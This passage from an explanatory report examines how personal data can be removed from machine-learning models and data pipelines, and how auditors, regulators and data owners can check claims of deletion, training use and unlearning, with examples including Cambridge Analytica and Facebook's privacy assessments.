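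The same paper offers the best remedy so far, which is distillation. When a new model with random weights learned to copy the outputs, it was about as slow to pick up Korean as the English-only model. Distillation therefore did not pass on most of the hidden ability, even when the copied model had gone through ordinary unlearning. Because this requires training a whole new model, Lee and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation, called UNDO, which partly overwrites the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. That is still a lot of computation, and the main experiments removed whole abilities from small models, so they did not test removing one person's record from a large model.

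For the budgeting customer, relearning is less worrying than compression, because anyone who fine-tunes a model on the customer's payments already has them. Relearning is more dangerous if fine-tuning on some of the data also restores the rest. The experiments with copyrighted books suggest it can, though researchers dispute how much of it comes back.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Even exact removal may not give the person who requested it what they want. Bogen and colleagues in computing, law and policy argued in December 2024 that removing data and suppressing outputs are separate goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

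A developer can delete a phone number from the training data and retrain, but the new model may still produce that number because it learned the format from other phone numbers. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him, having learned from people's licensed holiday photographs. A model that has learned from data about similar people may also infer a person's health from an address and other details in a prompt.

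Conversely, a model that refuses to repeat the customer's payments may still contain them. The group thinks that suppressing this output would probably not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove data from a model. If the complaint is only that the company had no consent to train on the data, removal may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about the person from other people's data.

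Technical researchers have mainly responded by accepting the distinction and defining the goals more precisely. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the effect of particular records and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. A deletion request calls for untraining. If the customer pays a third of their income in rent, as thousands of others do, untraining will barely change the model's predictions. It has a larger effect when the record is unusual, such as that of a tenant who pays a year's rent in one instalment, because the model has to memorise what it can't predict from other records. Removing a concept is harder to define, because the result should match a model that was never trained on any example of the concept, and it may be impossible to list all the examples.

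Yoon and colleagues would go further and keep the term "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data, with words such as suppression and editing for everything else. This would stop a vendor from presenting a refusal as a deletion, which helps clients who have to answer to a regulator. The narrower term wouldn't make it any easier to remove data from a large model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, treats suppression as the pragmatic choice because thorough removal may require changing every weight, which is difficult for a large model and can damage it.

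The argument matters less for credit scoring. A scoring model can't reproduce a customer's payments, and exact removal is often practical. But after removal, the lender can still use the model to score the customer's next application, and the score will be almost the same as before.

### Copies that other companies hold

In the cases so far, the company that received the request also had the model and the data. In the budgeting customer's pipeline, these are often split between companies. The customer sends the request to the app's operator, which has the payment records but no model. The developer has the model but knows the customer only as a code, if at all. To retrain the right shard, the developer needs to get that code from the operator or the training-set supplier, and needs its own record of which shard contained the code. If the supplier replaced the codes before selling the data,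 the developer can't find the customer's rows.

The lender may have only a copy of the weights. It can't retrain without the other customers' data, and it probably doesn't know the training order, which mattered in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) proposes a method for companies in this position that has a formal guarantee and uses a statistically similar substitute dataset. To use it, the lender must still know which records to remove, and it may not be entitled to see the customer's payments.

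Even a developer that removes the data perfectly changes only its own model. After that, other companies have to act.

| Copy of the model | Who can change it | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the developer's paid service | The developer | Replace it once for every client |
| Weights that a lender downloaded | The lender | Install the new version |
| A version that the lender fine-tuned | The lender | Fine-tune the new version again |
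| A compressed version | Whoever compressed it | Compress the new version and test it for returned content |
| A model distilled from the old one | Its developer | Test it, and distil again from the new version if necessary |

Data is easier to remove when it entered late in the pipeline. Suppose the scoring firm downloads a general language model and fine-tunes it on the app's payment references. If the firm still has the original download, it can drop the customer's references and repeat the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than training the whole model. This is exact unlearning for the data the firm itself added. A firm that overwrote the download would have to get it again, which might be impossible if the supplier had withdrawn the model. Companies that fine-tune on personal data should therefore keep the starting version.

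### Output filters and scheduled retraining

A developer that can't remove the data can put a filter on the model's outputs. The filter blocks any answer that contains the customer's name, phone number or payment references. It can start working on the day of the request and doesn't damage the model. It also has some legal precedent. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice required Google to remove certain search results from its European sites, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

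To filter a customer's data out of a model's answers, the developer has to keep the details that the customer asked it to delete. The filter may also block answers about other people with the same name, and miss a payment that the model describes in different words. A lender that downloads the weights can leave the filter out. A filter doesn't help with a scoring model, because the customer's data affects other people's scores without appearing in them.

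Scheduled retraining removes the data itself. At fixed intervals, the developer trains a new model without the records of everyone who has asked for removal. This takes the same amount of computation whether fifty people have asked or five thousand, and it needs no special design. A scoring firm that retrains on the first of every month could act on a request made on 2 February on 1 March, within the GDPR's usual deadline. The developer of a large language model might train a new one only once a year, and the old one would stay in use until then.

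The two methods work better together. The developer can filter the outputs until the next model is ready, then retire the old model and delete the filter's list. It also has to delete the old checkpoints, including any saved SISA slices that contain the customer's data, because someone could put them back into service.

Retiring a model only affects companies that buy access from the developer. A licence for downloaded weights could require users to switch to the latest version within 30 days of its release, and the developer could send them a reminder. But so far, few AI licences carry over from a model to the applications that use it.

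## What can an auditor verify?

If the scoring firm tells the budgeting customer that it has deleted the payments and retrained its model, the customer has no way to check. A regulator, a client with audit rights or an expert in a lawsuit can check part of the claim, depending on the evidence they can see. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
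|---|---|---|
| Contracts and policies | What a company promised, and when | Whether anyone kept the promise |
| Vendors' certificates | That a named person made a statement and may be liable if it is false | Whether that person checked |
| System logs and lineage | Which jobs ran on connected systems, and what they read and wrote | Manual copies, unconnected systems, entries that someone deleted |
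| Inspection of data stores | Whether a record is in a particular store on a particular day | Stores that nobody disclosed |
| Queries to a model | That the model can reproduce a text | Where it learned the text, and what it retains but does not output |
| Access to weights | How the model behaves under harsher tests, such as compression and fine-tuning | Which records produced the weights |
| Records of training | Which data produced the model, if the auditor can repeat the training | Data that the developer left out of the records |

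Most of this evidence comes from the company under audit, which may have reasons to make it look better. Xandr deleted documentation while it knew Datatilsynet was investigating. Evidence is more reliable if the company can't alter it, or if the company committed to its contents before it had any reason to change them.

### Cambridge Analytica's deletion certificate

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy in the same group as the British company SCL Elections. In June 2014 SCL signed a contract with Global Science Research (GSR), a company set up by the Cambridge University researcher Aleksandr Kogan. GSR was to collect Facebook profiles, predict people's personalities from them and match the results with American voter records, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Its app paid people a few dollars to take a survey and told them it would not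 download their names or other identifying information. It collected their Facebook user IDs anyway, along with data about their friends. The FTC counts at least 250,000 app users and at least 50 million of their friends.

At the time, Facebook allowed apps to collect friends' data only to improve the app for its users. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) explains that commercial use was not allowed. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and the SCL companies delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had. SCL's certificate, which its director Alexander Nix signed around 3 April 2017, described the data as "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage".

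The certificate did reflect some deletion work. In its final account to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 to find and delete GSR's data. Around the time Nix signed, they also ran scripts to delete more of it from linked databases, backups and cloud storage, so the first search had evidently missed some. Staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

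The regulator searched the company's premises under warrant in March 2018. It seized servers disconnected from the company's systems, which the on-site inspection the company had offered would have missed. It also obtained datasets that it believed combined the Facebook data, or data derived from it, with data from other sources. Copies turned up in personal Gmail accounts, and Kogan had shared data with a company called Eunoia Technologies and the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. The FTC alleged in 2019 that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it.

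The evidence doesn't show that Nix knew the certificate was wrong. Kogan's copies at a university were outside SCL's control, so even an honest certificate from SCL would have left the data in circulation. Enrichment also made the data harder to trace. SCL had merged the profiles into a larger database of voter and consumer records, then used them to score everyone in that database. A keyword search for Kogan's name would find a table called "kogan_import" but not a column of political scores.

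The ICO's inspection also had limits. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Several devices were encrypted or damaged, and investigators could not determine which of GSR's data, if any, had gone into a particular campaign. The ICO destroyed some material itself and otherwise required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies.

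A certificate is still useful if lying in it brings a penalty. In this case it didn't; none of the FTC's three charges against Cambridge Analytica concerned the certificate. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* explains that the company was bankrupt and did not respond, so the Commission accepted the allegations as fact without a hearing. Clarifai's assurance to the FTC that it deleted OkCupid's photos is the same kind of evidence as SCL's certificate, although Clarifai is still in business and could be punished for lying.

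### Facebook's outside assessor

Throughout this period, a 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an independent assessor examine its privacy practices every two years, and Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. According to EPIC (2018), a privacy organisation that obtained a redacted copy, the 2017 assessment found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The assessment covered the two years to 11 February 2017, during which GSR delivered the last of its data to SCL, newspapers reported on it and Facebook demanded its deletion.

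*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) describes the assessments of Google and Facebook as attestations, in which management states what its privacy programme consists of and the assessor looks for evidence to support the statement. Google's assessment covered only seven points, such as having a written programme and employees who work on it. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar.

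Even the FTC could not tell exactly what Facebook's assessment for 2013 to 2015 covered. In June 2015 it had to ask Facebook to clarify the scope, particularly for companies that Facebook had bought, according to Facebook's reply, released in 2018.

Gray gives the example of a password policy. An assessor can check that the company has a strong policy, or try to create an account with a weak password and see whether the system refuses. For data that leaves the company, the equivalent test is to follow some records to their recipients. An assessor at the budgeting app's operator might confirm that its contract with the scoring firm bans resale, that somebody approved the firm and that staff had privacy training. All of that could be true while the firm was reselling the payment data. According to Gray, the assessments did not map the flow of consumers' information at all.

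PwC reached the opposite conclusion two years later, after the scandal. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC found Facebook's procedures for handling incidents, including misuse of data by third parties, inadequate, and that Facebook had not properly authorised developers. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019 and rewrote the terms of the assessment. According to the FTC, the assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. The agency can approve or remove the assessor, and Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers could face personal penalties for a false certification.

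The new terms seem to have helped, since MLex reports that the first assessment under them found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's improvements. But an assessor whom Facebook pays still has no right to search the servers of a developer that received Facebook's data.

### Testing a model for a record

An auditor who can't see a developer's files may still be able to test its model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular record was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained one model to recognise how another behaves on its training records, and found that models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable to such tests. Tests for language models usually measure how well the model predicts a text, because training on a text makes the model predict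 it slightly better.

When few of the candidate records were in the training data, a positive test result is weak evidence that a particular record was. In an invented example, an auditor tests 10,000 customers' records, and the developer trained on 100 of them. If the test catches 5% of the records the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 5 records that were used and 99 that were not.

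| | Developer used the record | Developer did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags it | 5 | 99 | 104 |
| Test does not flag it | 95 | 9,801 | 9,896 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 5 of the 104 flagged records, or about 5%, were in the training data. If the budgeting customer's record is flagged, the odds are still about 20 to 1 that the developer never used it. A negative result is even less informative, lowering the chance that the developer used the record from 1% to 0.96%.

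The figures in the illustration are close to what researchers measure. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data and recipe the Allen Institute for AI has published. The researchers repeated a late stage of its training, covering 50 billion tokens, after inserting one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so the researchers could compare the two models directly, which a real auditor can never do.

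Even with a comparison model, the test caught only 3.8% of documents the model had seen once, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A refined score caught 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised that to 31.4%, but if only 1% of candidates were in the training data, about three in four flagged documents would still be false alarms. Tests without a comparison model did little better than guessing.

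The experiment also shows how an innocent developer could look guilty. Training on some academic papers made it easier for the model to predict others that the researchers had never inserted, and this shift was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) had found a related problem, that tests often flag records that closely resemble a training record. They describe how a company accused in court could use this to discredit the auditor. Bank transactions seem especially open to that defence, because many customers pay a similar rent on the first of the month.

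Larger comparisons give similar results. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of four sizes. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random training record above a random one from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results improved with model size but levelled off between 13 and 32 billion weights. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material.

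When the researchers made the training records and the outside records differ in other ways, the AUC of some tests moved by up to 0.42. A test can therefore score well just by telling old articles from new ones. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that even a powerful method that trains many comparison models had an AUC below 0.7 under typical training conditions. The method did better when the developer trained on the data more than once.

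An auditor can detect training more easily when the model has seen a paper repeatedly, and much more easily when testing for a whole collection. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the test caught most papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times. For a whole collection, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% error rate. The researchers needed 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only an earlier public version of the model.

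The app's operator is therefore in a better position than any of its customers, who each have one payment history and nothing to compare it with. The operator could hold back a random tenth of its records before selling the rest, and later test whether a model predicts the sold records better than the ones it kept.

### Why such tests can't prove use, and what can

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that to accuse a developer convincingly, the owner of the data must show that the test would rarely flag the data if the developer had not used it. To show this, the owner must know how the same model would behave without the data. But nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training set, and retraining a large model would cost too much.

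Researchers have tried several substitutes. They can test the model on articles published after its training ended, but those articles mention newer events and may differ in style. They can restrict the test to articles published just before and just after that date, but the results don't cover older articles, and the developer may have collected its data much earlier than the official date.

An author can also compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication itself affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia.

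The randomised experiment on OLMo 2 doesn't contradict this argument, because the researchers controlled the training. It also shows that even someone who solves the comparison problem can say very little about a single document.

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a marker record, which they call a canary, before the data leaves its owner. The owner chooses a random code from a large set of possible codes and hides it in the data. Later the owner measures how likely the model finds each code in the set and ranks them. If the model never saw the marker, the real code is no more likely than any other to come near the top. The chance that it ranks among the top k of N codes by luck is therefore at most

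k ÷ N

A nine-digit code has a billion possible values, so it would rank in the top ten by luck at most once in 100 million cases. The owner doesn't have to test them all. If the real code ranks above 9,999 others picked at random, the chance of a coincidence is one in 10,000. Calculating these odds doesn't require knowing the developer's training data, because the owner chose the code at random.

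The app's operator could add a few invented customers to each file it sells, with random codes in their payment references that differ for each buyer. If a developer's model recognises the codes from the scoring firm's file, the operator learns that its data reached the developer through that firm. The operator has to keep the codes secret and record them with someone independent, such as a notary, before the sale. Otherwise the developer could say that the operator picked the codes afterwards.

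A marker that appears only once in the training data may leave no more trace in the model than any other record, while one that appears many times is easier for a cleaning program to find and remove. A credit-scoring formula with 20 weights can't store a marker at all. A marker also proves only that the operator's file was in the training data, not that the budgeting customer's payments were, since the developer might have used only part of the file. Markers must be added before the data is shared, so they can't help with data that has already gone out.

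An owner of text can instead watermark it with a subtle preference for certain words that only the holder of a secret key can detect. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which this worked when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The method suits a publisher that generates its text with software, but not a bank, which can't reword its customers' payment records.

Verbatim extraction is also strong evidence that a model was trained on a passage, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, unusual passage that wasn't in its training data. But it doesn't prove where the developer got the passage. For example, researchers extracted Harry Potter text from Llama 3.1 70B, but the extracted text alone doesn't show whether it came from Books3 or another copy.

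### Checking that a model has forgotten

An auditor who wants to confirm unlearning must instead check that evidence of the data is missing. If a marker no longer gets a reaction, the developer may have removed it or only suppressed the output. An auditor with access to the weights can test for suppression by compressing the model to four bits or fine-tuning it briefly, both of which have brought back supposedly forgotten content in experiments. Content that returns proves that the unlearning failed, but if nothing returns, a better test might still find something.

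*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives a more basic reason for doubt, which is that different training data can lead to the same model. Suppose a model predicts every customer's rent share with one average. Shares of 0.3 and 0.5 give an average of 0.4, and so do shares of 0.2 and 0.6, so someone who sees only the 0.4 can't tell whether the customer with 0.5 was in the data. Neural networks learn from the average effect of a small batch of records at each step, so a dishonest developer could look for other batches with nearly the same effect and write a training log that leaves the customer out. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure a company ran and can't be read from the weights.

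Researchers disagree about how easy such a forgery would be. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same weights, and these conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. Earlier forgeries had matched only approximately, and small errors grew during training. An auditor who requires an exact match can therefore probably reject a forged log. But *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes ways for a developer to keep the influence of deleted data and still pass both checks that look for planted markers and checks that examine a record of the training.

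In practice, the auditor needs to repeat the work. *Unlearning at Scale* describes a logging method that would suit this well, because the auditor can repeat the logged steps without the customer's data and compare the weights. For the scoring firm's one-weight formula, the auditor needs only the remaining 99,999 rows and a spreadsheet. In both cases the auditor relies on the firm to hand over the real rows.

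### Proofs of training and signed hardware

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on a way for a developer to prove what it trained on. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the dataset, the code and the random seed. Changing any record afterwards would change the fingerprint.
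2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some intervals at random and repeats the training between their checkpoints.
4. The auditor compares the results with the saved checkpoints, allowing for the tiny differences that computer chips introduce.

Random checks are likely to expose a developer that trained on a whole undeclared dataset, but they will probably miss one person's record. Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, which takes 2% of the original computation. The auditor has an 88% chance of catching at least one falsified interval if the developer falsified 100, about an 18% chance if it falsified ten, and a 2% chance if it added the budgeting customer's payments during a single interval.

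A cryptographic proof covers every training step and lets the auditor check the result without seeing the data, but producing it takes a lot of computation. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 records per step. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 records would take 65 days. Checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, so such proofs remain far from practical for them.

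Attestation takes much less computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or change, then sign a statement about which code ran on which data. The auditor verifies the signature with the chip's manufacturer. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Training a model across many chips may slow down more, because the chips exchange far more data.

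The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to the memory. An auditor might reasonably worry about such an attack when the company under audit owns the building that houses the machine.

Neither technology can verify that its inputs are honest. If the scoring firm replaced the customer's code with a new one and fed in the same payments, the proof would be valid even though the customer's data was still there. A signed statement that a deletion program ran on one database doesn't show whether a copy remains in an employee's email. Neither technology can show that the app's operator was entitled to sell the payment data. Both do fix the dataset's contents at a certain date, so a company that lies has to do so early and keep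 the false version consistent.

### What official audits require

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, European regulators can carry out audits, enter premises and demand access to all the personal data they need. In the investigation that covered Cambridge Analytica, the ICO audited 14 organisations, including the main credit reference agencies and large data brokers, and a tribunal dismissed the Liberal Democrats' appeal against a compulsory audit. But regulators choose whom to audit and will never inspect most vendors in a pipeline, so much of the checking falls to controllers under the EDPB's Opinion 22/2024.

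From 1 January 2028, California will require every data broker to have an independent auditor check its compliance with the Delete Act every three years. CalPrivacy can demand the audit report. A good auditor would test the step that customers can't see, by sampling the requests that the broker marked "record not found" and searching its files for those people by other means. The auditor could also add invented people to the files, submit deletion requests for them and check whether the next cycle deletes them.

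The CCPA regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require yearly cybersecurity audits from businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant security risk. The first reports are due on 1 April 2028 from businesses with revenue over $100 million, and smaller businesses have one or two more years. The auditor can be an employee but must be independent and may not rely primarily on management's assertions, a rule the FTC also imposed on Facebook's assessor. These audits assess whether the data is safe from intruders and would not necessarily reveal its sale to a scoring firm.

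The risk assessments in the same regulations come closer to addressing that question. A business must weigh the risks to consumers before it sells personal information or uses it to train a system that will make significant decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. For activities that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. But the business writes the assessment itself, and the agency initially receives a summary and a signed statement.

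The agency has also begun auditing whole industries, starting with gig-economy platforms and concentrating on how they fulfil privacy requests, according to Ketch's *What is a privacy tabletop exercise*. Kayo, Chong and Myers, of the law firm Freshfields, advise other businesses to treat this audit as a preview and be ready to show how they comply. At the federal level, the IAPP reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said brokers buying sensitive data must take reasonable steps to check that people originally consented to its collection. A buyer can prove it took those steps much more easily with consent screens and test results kept from before the purchase than with a warranty.

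The best proof depends on the claim, and every kind leaves something to trust.

| Claim | Best available proof | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We deleted it" | An independent search of every store that the lineage records list, including backups and derived columns | A copy outside the connected systems |
| "We never trained on it" | A dataset fingerprint from before training, with random intervals repeated by the auditor | A few records slipped in between the checks, or the same data under other codes |
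| "You trained on our data" | Random marker records planted before the handoff, or long verbatim passages from the model | The developer may have got the data from someone else |
| "We removed it from the model" | Repeated training without the record that matches the new weights exactly | Older checkpoints, and copies of the model at other companies |
| "Our vendors follow the same terms" | The signed contract at each handoff, sample inspections of the vendors, and different markers for each one | A vendor that nobody listed |
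| "We use it only for the stated purpose" | Lineage records of every job that read the data, with software that blocks other purposes | Exports, spreadsheets and wrongly chosen tags |
| "Everyone consented" | The consent screens as people saw them, tested on the live app | Consent that people gave without understanding it |
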